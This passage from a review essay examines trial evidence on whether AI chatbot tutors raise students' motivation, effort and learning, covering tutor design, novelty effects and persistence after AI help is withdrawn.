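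*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) did not measure students' motivation. The trial's registration gave mathematics achievement as the primary outcome and listed no secondary outcomes. The evidence on attitudes comes from four focus groups with teachers, who described students rushing to class and asking for more time with Gemini, and students in the other classes begging to join. One teacher remembered being stopped outside by students who wanted to "play with the lab", which may have been enthusiasm for computers more than for mathematics. Another found the sessions hard to control because students who had trouble reading kept calling for help.

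### An after-school club in Nigeria

The Sierra Leonean students had no choice about their lessons. A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, comes closer to testing whether students will attend tutoring voluntarily. The trial, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), invited first-year students, most of them about 15 years old, at nine senior secondary schools to an after-school English programme. It held two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks in June and July 2024. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task.

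About 52% of the eligible students volunteered. They had done slightly better than the others in one term's exams and slightly worse in the next, so they were not clearly the strongest students. The researchers offered places to 657 volunteers, chosen by lottery. Average attendance was 72%, and only 3.5% of those offered a place never came. If the schools had offered every volunteer a place and attendance had stayed the same, about 37% of eligible students (0.52 × 0.72) would have been at a typical session, far more than 5%.

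The students who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not, and 0.31 SD higher on a test that also covered computers and AI. The comparison group received no extra sessions, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours of English and the teachers' attention. The size of the effect is also uncertain because completion of the final test was low and uneven, at 64% among students with a place and 50% among those without. De Simone and colleagues checked how far the missing scores could distort the results and still found a positive effect.

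Students with better earlier exam results attended more sessions, as did those from better-off families, so attendance did not depend on motivation alone, though keen students may well have come more often. The researchers estimate that each extra day of attendance added about 0.03 SD. They based this estimate on the lottery rather than on a direct comparison of regular and irregular attenders. Their projection that a full year could bring gains of more than 1.2 SD is much less certain, because it assumes that students would keep attending and that later weeks would help as much as early ones.

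De Simone and colleagues report no measure of how students felt about English or the chatbot. They do mention that some students who had lost the lottery got into the sessions anyway, especially in the first weeks, because teachers were unwilling to keep them out. These students evidently wanted something the club offered. It may have been the chatbot, or it may have been the computers, since this was one of the first chances many of the poorer students in the programme had to use one.

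## Does the tutor's design decide how much effort students make?

In the Turkish trial, an open chatbot lowered exam scores, but a guard-railed tutor based on the same model did not. This suggests that developers can protect students' effort by making answers harder to get, either by adding guardrails or by making the tutor unavailable until the student has worked alone for a while. The reasoning is that students will ask too soon for an answer they can get with one message, and an obstacle gives them time to think.

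The opposing view is that students pace themselves well enough and that restrictions get in their way. A student who misunderstands a definition on the first page and has to wait ten minutes to ask about it may read the next six pages without following them. A restriction also treats a student who is stuck the same as one who wants to avoid the work. If a student experiences the restriction as control, self-determination theory predicts that her motivation will also suffer.

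### A ten-minute delay in Berlin

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, by the economists Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke, reports a direct test of these views. In February 2025, 334 students came to a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, where they had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook for a multiple-choice test. The researchers randomly assigned 112 students to study the text alone, 102 to study it with a GPT-4 tutor for the whole 25 minutes, and 120 to have the tutor only for the last 15. Students with the tutor could ask it anything, and it looked up relevant passages in the course material before it replied. Nobody had the text or the tutor during the test.

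The researchers expected the delay to help. They reasoned that many students find chatting more pleasant than reading and care about pleasure as well as scores, so students with open access would read too little. They registered this prediction before they collected any data, and it turned out to be wrong. The effects below are differences from the students who had only the text:

| | Open access | Access after ten minutes |
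|---|---|---|
| Test score | +0.34 SD | +0.13 SD (not significant) |
| Enjoyment of preparing for the test | +0.20 SD (not significant) | +0.31 SD |
| Number of answers students thought they got right | +0.20 SD (significant at the 10% level) | +0.22 SD |
| Minutes of reading before the first message | 5.7 | 11.2 |

Students with open access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066, 95% confidence interval from about 0 to about 0.4 SD). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the delay did not help than that it did harm.

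Students with open access to the tutor read for almost six minutes before writing to it, then wrote more often as the session went on. Students who had to read before the chat opened sent a burst of messages as soon as it did, and fewer after that. They sent 7.0 messages on average, compared with 6.1 from students with open access, but the difference was not significant. Fischer and colleagues think that questions accumulated during the compulsory reading, while students with open access could clear up each confusion as it arose.

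This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers measured reading only up to the first message, so a student who wrote to the tutor in the sixth minute may or may not have gone back to the text. The content of the messages also fits the explanation poorly. Students with open access devoted about 7 percentage points more of their messages to summaries, simplified explanations and other aids to memory than students who had to wait, and about 8 points less to understanding concepts. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level.

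There is no clear evidence that students enjoyed the preparation more with delayed access than with open access. Delayed access raised enjoyment of the preparation significantly and open access did not, but the two estimates are only 0.11 SD apart, and a difference of that size would be unremarkable if the delay had no effect on enjoyment (p = 0.39). Neither kind of access measurably changed how much students enjoyed taking the test.

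Students' opinions about pacing did not match their own behaviour. After the test, the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to an AI tutor to get the best possible score. Students who had used the tutor said about 15.5 minutes on average, and those who had not used it said about 17. The students with open access had waited barely a third as long as they recommended, and they got the best results.

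Some students may pace themselves better than others. To compare them, the researchers combined the two groups that had the tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.35 SD among students who seldom put off important learning tasks. Procrastinators gained 0.13 SD, which was not significant, but the difference between procrastinators and other students was not significant either. A liking for distraction seemed to matter more. Students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the experiment gained 0.50 SD, while those who cared more gained almost nothing (0.02 SD). Fischer and colleagues call these results "merely suggestive" because the comparisons have low statistical power and do not correct for testing several student characteristics.

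### A paid test and nothing to copy

The Berlin students had little to gain from a shortcut. They earned €0.25 for each correct answer on the test and had no exercises to hand in, so the tutor could help them earn money only by helping them understand or remember the text. They also could not finish early. A student who asked for a summary in the first minute still had to stay in her cubicle for the other 24, without phone games or other websites to pass the time.

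The Berlin experiment shows that university students can use an open tutor sensibly for 25 minutes when they are rewarded for understanding. This is weak evidence about how a 14-year-old would use one for homework due the next day. A student who pastes algebra homework into a chatbot gets the marks and has the rest of the evening free. Students may seek answers even when no marks are at stake, since those in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues often asked for solutions to ungraded exercises.

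### Three correct answers in a row

Oreopoulos and colleagues left shortcuts available but tried to make them useless. In late March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one mathematics lesson on a practice website called NUMI. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on to the next part, while the others could move on much more freely. Under the stricter rule, reading the solution to one question does not let a student move on, because she still has to solve the next question herself.

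The researchers also randomly gave about half the students an AI tutor, independently of the rule. Without it, a student who made a mistake saw a worked solution. FutureEd's *From the Field* points out that a student can easily skim such a solution without finding out what went wrong. With the tutor, her first mistake started a conversation that led her through the solution with a question at each step. She could also ask for help getting started before she answered. The tutor then asked her to choose between two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception. It never stated the final answer.

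This design makes it possible to see what the rule and the tutor each did, and what they did together. The averages below, worked out from the published estimates, are for the first of the lesson's two exercises:

| | Questions completed | Answered correctly | Reached three in a row | Minutes from first to last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no AI | 5.2 | 2.2 | 30% | 9.0 |
| Rule, no AI | 9.8 | 3.5 | 58% | 15.7 |
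| No rule, AI | 4.2 | 2.1 | 28% | 10.6 |
| Rule and AI | 6.9 | 3.2 | 57% | 16.9 |

Among students without AI, the rule added 4.62 questions, nearly doubling their practice, but they answered only 1.23 of the extra questions correctly. Some students may have guessed until they had a lucky streak. The rule also kept students who struggled with the topic practising longest, which would lower the success rate even if everyone was trying. It also took time from the rest of the lesson. Across students with and without AI, 56% of those under the rule started the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others.

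The extra practice did not produce measurable learning among students without AI. About a week later, students took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not. The rule by itself made no detectable difference to either score, even though it increased the number of practice questions more than any other feature in the experiment.

The tutor had almost the opposite effect on practice. Students who had it completed fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. The clearest change came after mistakes. Among students under the rule, the next answer after a mistake was correct 40% of the time with the tutor and 32% without it. Students with the tutor needed about 2.2 further attempts to get a question right, compared with 3.2 for those without it, but spent 8.2 minutes on those attempts instead of 5.3.

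Students may not have spent all of that time thinking. The website ran slowly in some sessions early in the week, and the tutor required more exchanges with the site than the worked solutions did. The comparison is also not fully random. The tutor made mistakes less common, so the students who made them may have differed between the groups. When the researchers counted only each student's first mistake, students with the tutor were still about 7 percentage points more likely to get the next answer right. But they were 5 points less likely to reach three correct answers in a row afterwards, perhaps because the lesson ended first.

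A week later, among students under the rule, 40.2% of those who had used the tutor answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had not. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, which is consistent with the tutor having helped with the material itself. Without the rule, the tutor brought no gain. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the tutor and the rule may work best together, since the rule gives students a reason to keep going after a mistake and the tutor makes the next attempt more useful. The estimates are too imprecise to settle this.

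Students also used the tutor far more than one might expect, given Oreopoulos and Low's finding that the typical student in the district messaged Khanmigo on only a third of her practice days. During the single NUMI lesson, students with both the tutor and the rule on average asked for help getting started twice and went through 2.3 guided solutions. About 42% typed at least one substantive message about mathematics. Much of this use happened because the tutor started the conversation, and the tutor was also new to the students, so it does not show that they would have sought help unprompted.

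It is also unclear whether students liked the tutor. The researchers analysed practice records and test scores, and they report no survey of enjoyment, interest or motivation. Students might feel supported or trapped when the tutor leads them through one mistake for several minutes. Oreopoulos and colleagues recognise this danger and describe the aim as "productive friction", meaning enough resistance to stop students from rushing but not so much that they give up. One lesson is too short to find out where that limit lies. The AEA RCT Registry's *NUMI* entry describes a longer trial, planned to run from August 2026 to June 2027 with roughly 1,500 to 2,100 students.

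### Harder or easier problems in Taipei

A tutor's design also includes the problems it sets. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the exercises but not the chatbot. Angel Chung, who led the work, argues in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that a chatbot that only responds to questions is of limited use to students who don't know what to ask. On this view, the software should choose the next problem for them.

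The trial ran for five months in 2025 at ten high schools in Taipei, as part of an introductory Python programming course. All students had the same lessons and the same guard-railed tutor, and had to solve each problem before seeing the next. Half of them, chosen at random, worked through each module in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

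The algorithm estimates how well a student performs at the start of a module, how quickly she improves and how good she could become with practice. After each problem, it updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts she needed and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulates many sequences of problems, finds the one that should improve her performance the most, and gives her the first problem in it.

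Suppose two students both solve a problem about loops. One needs two attempts and asks the chatbot what a particular line does, while the other needs nine and keeps asking for the answer. A program that recorded only whether they solved the problem would treat them alike, but this algorithm can identify the first student as probably ready for something harder.

In the main analysis of 770 students, those with adjusted difficulty scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without computers. Self-described beginners gained 0.22 SD, while those with more experience gained almost nothing.

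Students in the two groups completed nearly the same number of problems, but those whose problems were adjusted for difficulty made more attempts and worked longer. They spent about an hour on each module, compared with half an hour or less for the other students, according to The Hechinger Report. A language model also rated their conversations with the chatbot higher, giving high marks for seeking explanations and low marks for seeking answers. The chatbot's instructions were identical in both groups, so the choice of problems alone changed how students used it.

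Chung and colleagues describe this as greater engagement and estimate that it accounts for essentially the whole gain in exam scores. They calculated how much of the difference in scores disappears after adjusting for time or attempts. This method works only if no unmeasured factor affected both effort and results, and they acknowledge that a moderate amount of such hidden influence would remove the effect.

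The extra time may reflect harder problems rather than greater willingness to work. Students with adjusted difficulty got harder problems on average and had to solve each one before moving on. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain the better exam results, because harder problems did not significantly improve scores in an earlier pilot study. But that analysis included only 28 students, far too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

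Most students in both groups did only the problems the course required, although each module contained many optional ones. If adjusting the difficulty had made programming itself more attractive, some students might have gone on to the optional problems. The students who got adjusted difficulty worked harder on the required problems but, as far as the averages show, did not choose to do more.

These students were also easier to engage than most. They had volunteered for a course that offered a certificate they could use in college applications, and The Hechinger Report describes many of them as highly motivated, with highly educated parents. The researchers surveyed their motivation at the start, but based the conclusions about engagement on time, attempts and chats, not on how students felt by the end.

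### Teaching students how to ask

Teachers can change how students use a tutor even when its design stays the same. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) compared advising students to use a course assistant with advising them on how to use it. The study included about 300 students in a required course in econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, at a selective university in Chile. All of them had access to the assistant, a version of ChatGPT that drew on ten semesters of course materials.

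Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who reported using it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but the increase was significant only at the 10% level. Students did not find the assistant significantly more useful, and their exam results did not measurably improve.

Before the final exam, about half of the students, chosen by a new lottery, received three different emails. These suggested working through problems step by step with the assistant, asking it for practice questions and feedback, and checking its answers. Reported use again rose by 11 points, but this time exam grades also rose, by 0.22 SD. The pass rate rose by 13 points, from 65%. For the business students, the gain came from the open questions, where they had to set out their reasoning, and not from the multiple-choice part.

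The guided students also rated the assistant's usefulness higher, by an average of 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.38 SD). More of them said they had used it fully as a tutor (46%, compared with 34% of the others), though average ratings on the six-point scale for tutor-like use did not differ significantly between the groups.

Both sets of emails raised use by about the same amount, so how well students used the chatbot is a natural explanation for the different exam results, but there are others. The final exam mattered more for students' progress through their degree, so they may have been readier to act on any advice. The emails about how to study may also have helped directly, because students can work step by step and test themselves without a chatbot. Gallegos had no record of the conversations and relied on a questionnaire that students filled in just before the exam. Students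 who had recently read three emails recommending tutor-like use may have been more inclined to report it.

The advice may have drawn some attention away from other work. On a five-point scale, guided students rated the usefulness of the course readings a third of a point lower than other students did. The higher rating for the assistant is encouraging, but it concerns a study tool. In the terms of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, it resembles value and usefulness more than interest and enjoyment, and the questionnaire had no question about whether students had come to like econometrics.

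A smaller study in the Netherlands, *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2026), kept the conversations that 18 students in a programming class had with a chatbot built into the page where they wrote their code. The researchers sorted the messages by whether the student wanted an answer ("fix my code") or wanted to understand the problem ("what is the difference between = and ==?"). Students who sought answers in a larger share of their messages during the first six weeks did much worse on the midterm exam, with a correlation of −0.85, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

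The chatbot already had instructions to guide students with questions and avoid direct solutions. Students still tried to get solutions from it, and 19% of their messages were exercise questions copied from the page. So students can keep seeking solutions even when a tutor is designed to withhold them. However, the correlation with grades does not show that seeking solutions harmed students, because those with less programming experience tended to use the chatbot more, and students who are already lost have more reason to ask for the answer.

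Halfway through the course, the class discussed the difference between the two kinds of request, and each student reviewed her own messages with a researcher. Among the 14 students with enough data to compare, the share of answer-seeking messages then fell significantly. They also consulted the chatbot more often after their code had worked. Before, they had typically hit an error, asked for a fix and pasted it in. Average exam grades rose from 7.28 to 7.56 on the Dutch ten-point scale, but the change was not significant (p = 0.083).

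Valle Torre and colleagues describe one student, whom they call Sam, who applied the lesson. Sam sought answers in 58% of messages at first, and sought understanding in 64% afterwards. Sam's grade still fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Better questions may not be enough for a student who lacks the basics to understand the replies.

The researchers attribute the change in behaviour to the lesson, but the evidence is weak. They compared the class with 19 students at another school who used the chatbot without guidance. They did not assign the schools at random, and answer-seeking also tended to fall at the other school, though the figures there fluctuated and became sparse as students stopped using the chatbot. With so few students, one or two unusual cases could also account for much of the result.

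### What changed behaviour and what changed feelings

The experiments leave little doubt that design affects what students do. In Tennessee, students without AI practised nearly twice as much under a rule about progress, even though the videos and questions were the same. A different choice of problems roughly doubled the time students in Taipei spent on each module with the same chatbot. Keeping the tutor closed for ten minutes also changed students' behaviour, but there was no sign that this helped them.

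Adjusted difficulty and advice on how to use the tutor had the clearest benefits for unaided exam results. The first gave students more suitable work, and the second gave them a better idea of what to ask for. Neither made answers harder to get, but this doesn't show that guardrails are unnecessary, because the tutors in Taipei and Tennessee already withheld answers from everyone who used them. Nobody in these trials tested whether adjusted difficulty or guided corrections would still work if students also had an open chatbot and could get past a hard problem by pasting it in.

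In the Tennessee results, students who had only the rule did the most questions but showed no measurable gain, while students who had both the rule and the tutor did fewer questions and may have learned slightly more. A school that judged the tutor by the number of problems completed would conclude that it had made students lazier, and would miss any gain in learning.

Much less is known about how a tutor's design affects students' feelings, because only the experiments in Berlin and Chile tested whether it changed their opinions of their studying or their tutor. In Chile, the advice that improved exam grades also made the assistant seem more useful. In Berlin, waiting for the tutor made preparation more enjoyable than studying the text alone and made students more confident, but did not clearly raise their scores. Open access clearly raised scores, with no clear gain in enjoyment. Enjoyment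 did not differ reliably between the two tutor groups, so these results don't show that the more effective design was less pleasant, but a school could not have identified it by asking students which version they enjoyed.

Effort changed most in the trials in Tennessee and Taipei, but it is not known whether students enjoyed the extra effort or merely put up with it. A student who spends an hour on a Python module instead of half an hour may be absorbed in it or may just want to finish.

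## Does higher motivation last once the novelty or the tutor is gone?

Increased motivation can fade because students get used to the tutor or because they lose access to it. A student might enjoy using a chatbot all year, then find algebra duller than before when her school cancels the subscription. Another might tire of the chatbot within a month but keep an interest in algebra that it helped to start. Most of the favourable trials provide no evidence on either outcome, because the researchers asked about motivation only once, soon after students had used the tutor. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of chatbots in education and health, reports the same limitation in the educational studies it covers, which were one-off or short-term and did not establish whether the effects lasted.

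### How novelty wears off

Researchers have worried about novelty effects in educational technology since the 1960s. How long these effects last depends on the technology, according to *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a study of people who used an AI tool repeatedly. People abandon some tools once the novelty wears off, but they continue to find many others useful, and familiarity can increase users' engagement.

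Falling ratings alone do not show that a tutor's benefit was only novelty. Suppose a class with a chatbot rates its homework 4.8 in the first week and 4.2 in the tenth, while a class without one goes from 4.0 to 3.6. The first class's rating has dropped by 0.6 points, but both classes share 0.4 points of that decline, perhaps because everyone is tired by the end of term. The chatbot's advantage has only shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6. A researcher without a comparison class would probably attribute the whole drop to novelty.

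Students may also lose enthusiasm because they have discovered a tool's faults. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Introductory Computer Science Education* (2024) describes a semester-long study of CodeTutor, a programming tutor. The longer students used it, the less they trusted its accuracy, and they became slightly less keen on it as a replacement for a teaching assistant. Their opinions of how it affected their critical thinking, independent learning and grasp of programming syntax did not change significantly. These are attitudes to the tutor rather than to programming, and the loss of trust may have been justified.

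### A chatbot and a human partner in Japan

The clearest experiment on novelty predates language-model tutors. Fryer, Ainley and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulating and sustaining interest in a language course*, studied 122 students in compulsory English classes at a private Japanese university. The students did three speaking tasks, three weeks apart. They did each task twice, a week apart, once with another student and once with Cleverbot, a chatbot that based its replies on past conversations. Half of each class, chosen at random, started with the chatbot. Everyone had tried Cleverbot three weeks before the first task, which should have removed some of its novelty.

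After each conversation, students rated five statements, such as "I enjoyed learning English in this activity", from 1 to 6. The averages were as follows:

| Partner | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.85 | 3.72 | 3.75 |

Interest in the chatbot tasks fell by 0.40 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, after the first task and then levelled off. Interest in the tasks with a human partner did not change significantly. Interest was significantly lower with the chatbot than with the human partner in the second and third tasks, but not in the first.

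Fryer and colleagues call this a novelty effect, and the timing fits. However, they had expected students to prefer the chatbot at first, and students did not. If novelty raised the chatbot's first rating, it raised it only to the level of an ordinary classmate's. The researchers suggest that students may instead have decided after one try that talking to Cleverbot was not a real conversation. Every student also had both partners and would have found it hard not to compare them, which may have lowered the chatbot's ratings more than repeated use alone would have.

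The team also examined whether interest in the tasks carried over to the course. Students who were more interested in the second task with a human partner reported more interest in the course at the end, after accounting for their interest near the start. Interest in the chatbot task did not improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that the chatbot failed to build interest, because interest in the two versions of the task was so closely correlated (0.85) that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. No students took the course without the chatbot, so its effect on interest in the course is unknown.

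*Chatbot learning partners*, by Fryer, Nakao and Thompson, reports that when 91 of the students repeated the exercise the next semester, their interest in the chatbot had partly recovered since the second task but was still below its initial level. The researchers call the recovery moderate, but their published test figures imply a rise of only about 0.2 points, which would be significant in a one-sided test but not in the usual two-sided one. If the recovery is real, a few months without the chatbot may have made it feel fresh again. The researchers suggest that teachers could space out its use for this reason.

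These results may not apply to newer chatbots. Some students complained that Cleverbot gave nonsensical answers, and many had technical trouble, such as speech recognition errors. Language models hold a conversation far better, so students have less reason to be disappointed after the first try, though the novelty would still wear off. Students who thought the chatbot helped them learn more than they otherwise would were more interested than average, even if they had trouble communicating with it. This suggests that a tutor may hold students' interest longer if they can see that they are learning from it.

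### Repeated measurements with newer tools

Few studies have measured motivation several times while students used a language model, and most of those are small. *Beyond Linear Growth* followed 26 Chinese undergraduates through an 11-week course on academic writing in English, taking measurements 11 times. The students used generative AI with support from a teacher. Their willingness to write fell midway through the course and then appeared to rise again towards the end. Their enjoyment of the technology stayed fairly steady, and their anxiety about it generally declined.

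The study found a decline in its first half, which would have looked like fading novelty if measurement had stopped there, and growth in its second half. The technology may not have caused either change, since some weeks of a writing course are harder than others. The analysis also included only students with complete records, who may have been more committed than those who missed a session.

Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, studied a class of 23 third-graders who used an AI mathematics platform for a semester of about four months. The platform offers games, chooses problems to suit each child and gives automatic feedback, so it is closer to adaptive practice software than to a chatbot. Interest in mathematics rose significantly in the first month, but the increase did not last to the end of the semester, particularly among children who were less interested at the start. Test scores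 rose most between the first and second months, after the early rise in interest.

Fading novelty would explain this pattern, but so would harder material or the usual decline in interest over a school year. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison class without the platform. It does show that rising scores in the second month don't necessarily mean children are becoming more interested in mathematics.

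Teachers may affect how soon students tire of AI. In *The human touch in AI*, language learners who practised with AI without a teacher's guidance showed signs of disengagement around weeks 9 to 12, while those who also had a teacher's support were better able to stay motivated. One student without a teacher's guidance was delighted at first to choose the topics of the practice games and picked science for a month, but by week 12 felt stuck with easy science games and was afraid to try politics without a teacher's help. Another said that talking to the AI felt futuristic at first but lonely by week 10. These accounts come from journals and interviews, so they are better evidence of why some students lost interest than of how many did.

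Students in these accounts were bored partly because they lacked challenge and company, which more new features would not provide. A chatbot that lets students choose everything may satisfy their need for autonomy for a few weeks without meeting their needs for competence and relatedness.

The trial in Verona offers some evidence that a gain in interest can outlast the first few days. Its 0.59 SD gain in interest in homework was an average over about eight weekly ratings. If the whole gain had come from the first week, that week's gain would have been about 4.7 SD (8 × 0.59), which is not believable on a six-point scale. The gain must have lasted at least several weeks, although the average does not show whether it was shrinking.

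### Why longer studies can show larger effects

In the pooled results of the review by Huang and colleagues, effects on motivation and related outcomes were largest in studies that lasted more than eight weeks, which seems to contradict the idea that novelty drives them. The same was true of knowledge and skills, where the average effect was 1.02 SD in studies longer than eight weeks and 0.39 SD in studies of one to four weeks. The reviewers call this a "dose–response" pattern, as if more time with a language model produced more benefit.

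Short studies may underestimate how much language-model tutors improve motivation. *Revising with Humans and AI*, a study of feedback on English essays, suggests that motivation often develops more slowly than performance, especially while students are still adapting to an unfamiliar tool. A student may need a run of successes before she believes that she can write well, and a two-week trial would end too soon to detect the change.

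Comparing short studies with long ones cannot show how a student's motivation changes over time. Suppose some researchers test a chatbot as a simple reference tool for two weeks and find a 0.3 SD increase in motivation. Others build a tutor into a whole course. Their students' motivation is 1.2 SD higher than the comparison group's in week two, but the researchers measure it only in week ten, when it is 0.9 SD higher. A review would record 0.3 SD for the short study and 0.9 SD for the long one, so motivation would seem to grow with use, even though it fell during the long study and nobody measured it after the short one ended.

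Long studies may also report higher motivation than short ones because of which classes and students stay in them, even if nobody's motivation has grown. A teacher is more likely to keep a project going for a semester if her students like it, and students who dislike it may leave before the final questionnaire.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, cite studies with conflicting results. In one that lasted seven months, continued use of generative AI partly met students' psychological needs and helped them stay enthusiastic. In another, after ten weeks, students who had used ChatGPT were less motivated to learn English than those who had not. Across 42 controlled studies, the review found an average gain of 0.76 SD, but the results varied so much (*I*² = 94%) that the average is a poor predictor of the effect in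 any particular course. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the same students repeatedly, with and without the tutor.

### When the feedback stopped

A tutor may hold students' interest for a year yet have no lasting effect once they stop using it. Three known studies measured students' motivation, persistence or working speed after a language model's help had stopped, not counting trials in which students received comments only once.

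The most detailed study is *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025), the trial with 257 beginners at a European university. Its 141 optional programming tasks came in 14 modules, usually one a week. In the first half of each module, 129 of the students could get GPT-4 feedback when their code failed to compile. The feedback explained the error, suggested a way to fix it and reminded them of the underlying concept, but did not include the corrected code. In the second half, these students saw only the standard error messages, as the other 128 did throughout.

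The researchers calculated eight measures of persistence from 43,795 submissions. The figures below are the estimated differences between students with and without GPT-4 feedback, adjusted for their scores on an initial test. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Feedback on | Feedback off |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per task | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Tasks with an unusually large number of submissions | −1.4 points | +2.9 points |
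| Tasks solved | +2.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Score on the last submission (out of 100) | +2.9* | +1.6 |
| Time from first to last submission | −33 seconds | +43 seconds |
| Tasks that took unusually long | −9.8 points* | +1.3 points |
| Tasks with a break of two hours or more | −3.5 points* | −1.2 points |
| Tasks left unsolved after seven or more submissions | −2.5 points* | +1.9 points |

After the feedback stopped, none of the eight differences was significant. The only remaining benefit was on the hardest tasks, where students who had received feedback earlier were less likely to take unusually long. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons.

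After students lost the feedback, the gain in final scores fell by about half, and the trial was too imprecise to distinguish the small remaining gain from zero. The reduction in fruitless attempts disappeared completely. Students who had lost the feedback did not do significantly worse than students who had never had it, so there was no clear sign of harm.

These are measures of behaviour and may have little to do with motivation. A student who understands an error message fixes the error sooner, so she has less reason to take a break, however she feels about programming. When the explanations stop, the messages become hard to understand again. Students also saw few explanations, because compiler errors occurred in less than a tenth of submissions. The feedback returned with each new module, so students never had to get used to working without it permanently.

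Chen and colleagues report that in a similar trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, some benefit remained after the tutor was gone. Students who had received GPT-4o explanations later took a test without them. They finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the other students, and fixed their errors faster, but they did not score higher. They had probably learned to deal with common errors, which is useful but is not evidence of greater interest.

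Only the third study measured motivation itself. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?*, a review of research on college students learning English, describes a study of 69 learners whose motivation rose significantly after a programme with ChatGPT but had declined by a delayed test. The learners attributed the rise to better skills, enjoyment, the supportive setting and a clearer view of their own learning. The decline does not show that the whole gain was temporary, because motivation may still have been above its starting level.

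### Less motivation for the next task

Losing AI help might also leave people less motivated than if they had never had it. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments that tested this, published by Wu, Liu and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The 3,500 participants did work tasks, such as drafting an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided. After switching to unaided work, the ChatGPT users reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation and a 20% increase in boredom.

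The researchers think participants felt disconnected from work they had not fully controlled. Writing a performance review becomes less engaging when people leave the thinking to software. The same could happen to a student whose chatbot writes her essays, but these participants were not trying to learn anything, and ChatGPT produced the work for them instead of teaching them to do it. The percentages also cannot be compared directly with effects from classroom trials, which are measured in standard deviations.

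*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports experiments on whether people give up on problems after losing AI help. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave some of them GPT-5 for a series of fraction or reading problems. They had supplied GPT-5 with the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could get the correct answer by typing a single word. They then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, their pay did not depend on their answers, and mistakes carried no penalty.

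| Experiment | People in the analysis | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 0.020 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 10% | 7% | 0.239 |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 0.008 |

The first result is unreliable because the researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could pass this threshold by copying. The analysis lost 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining comparison group was probably better at fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the difference in skipping was small and not significant. Weighted by precision, the second and third experiments together suggest that skipping increased by about 0.17 SD.

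Liu, Christian and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong guess. As in the free-choice test, nobody had to continue. But skipping may also reflect weaker skills, because people who have let GPT-5 do their fractions have practised less, and a problem that looks impossible is more tempting to skip. In all three experiments, those who had used AI also solved fewer of the final problems.

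Persistence seems to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of GPT-5 users who said they had mainly used it to get answers skipped 13% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had used it for hints or clarification skipped 5%, slightly less than the comparison group. The groups had performed similarly on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more persistent all along. The researchers did not test a tutor with guardrails against giving answers, which would have removed that choice.

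These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. The results show that AI help with fractions can make some people less willing to continue in the next few minutes. It is unknown whether this reluctance would last until the next day or build up over a school year.

### Contrast and felt competence

Liu, Christian and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner, which lead to different predictions about how the effect changes over time. The first is the contrast with a chatbot that finishes tasks in seconds. People adjust their idea of how long a task should take, and unaided work then feels harder than it used to. The second is that people feel less competent. If they always have help, they never find out what they can do alone, so they have less reason to believe that effort will pay off.

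Dana, the invented student, copies 12 of her 20 weekly algebra problems from the chatbot. Suppose her school switches it off in June. If the problem is the contrast between working with the chatbot and working without it, her motivation should drop at once because 20 problems by hand now feel endless, even though she did that many every week before she had the chatbot. The drop should shrink over the following weeks as she gets used to the work again, and it should happen even if she has learned all the algebra she needs.

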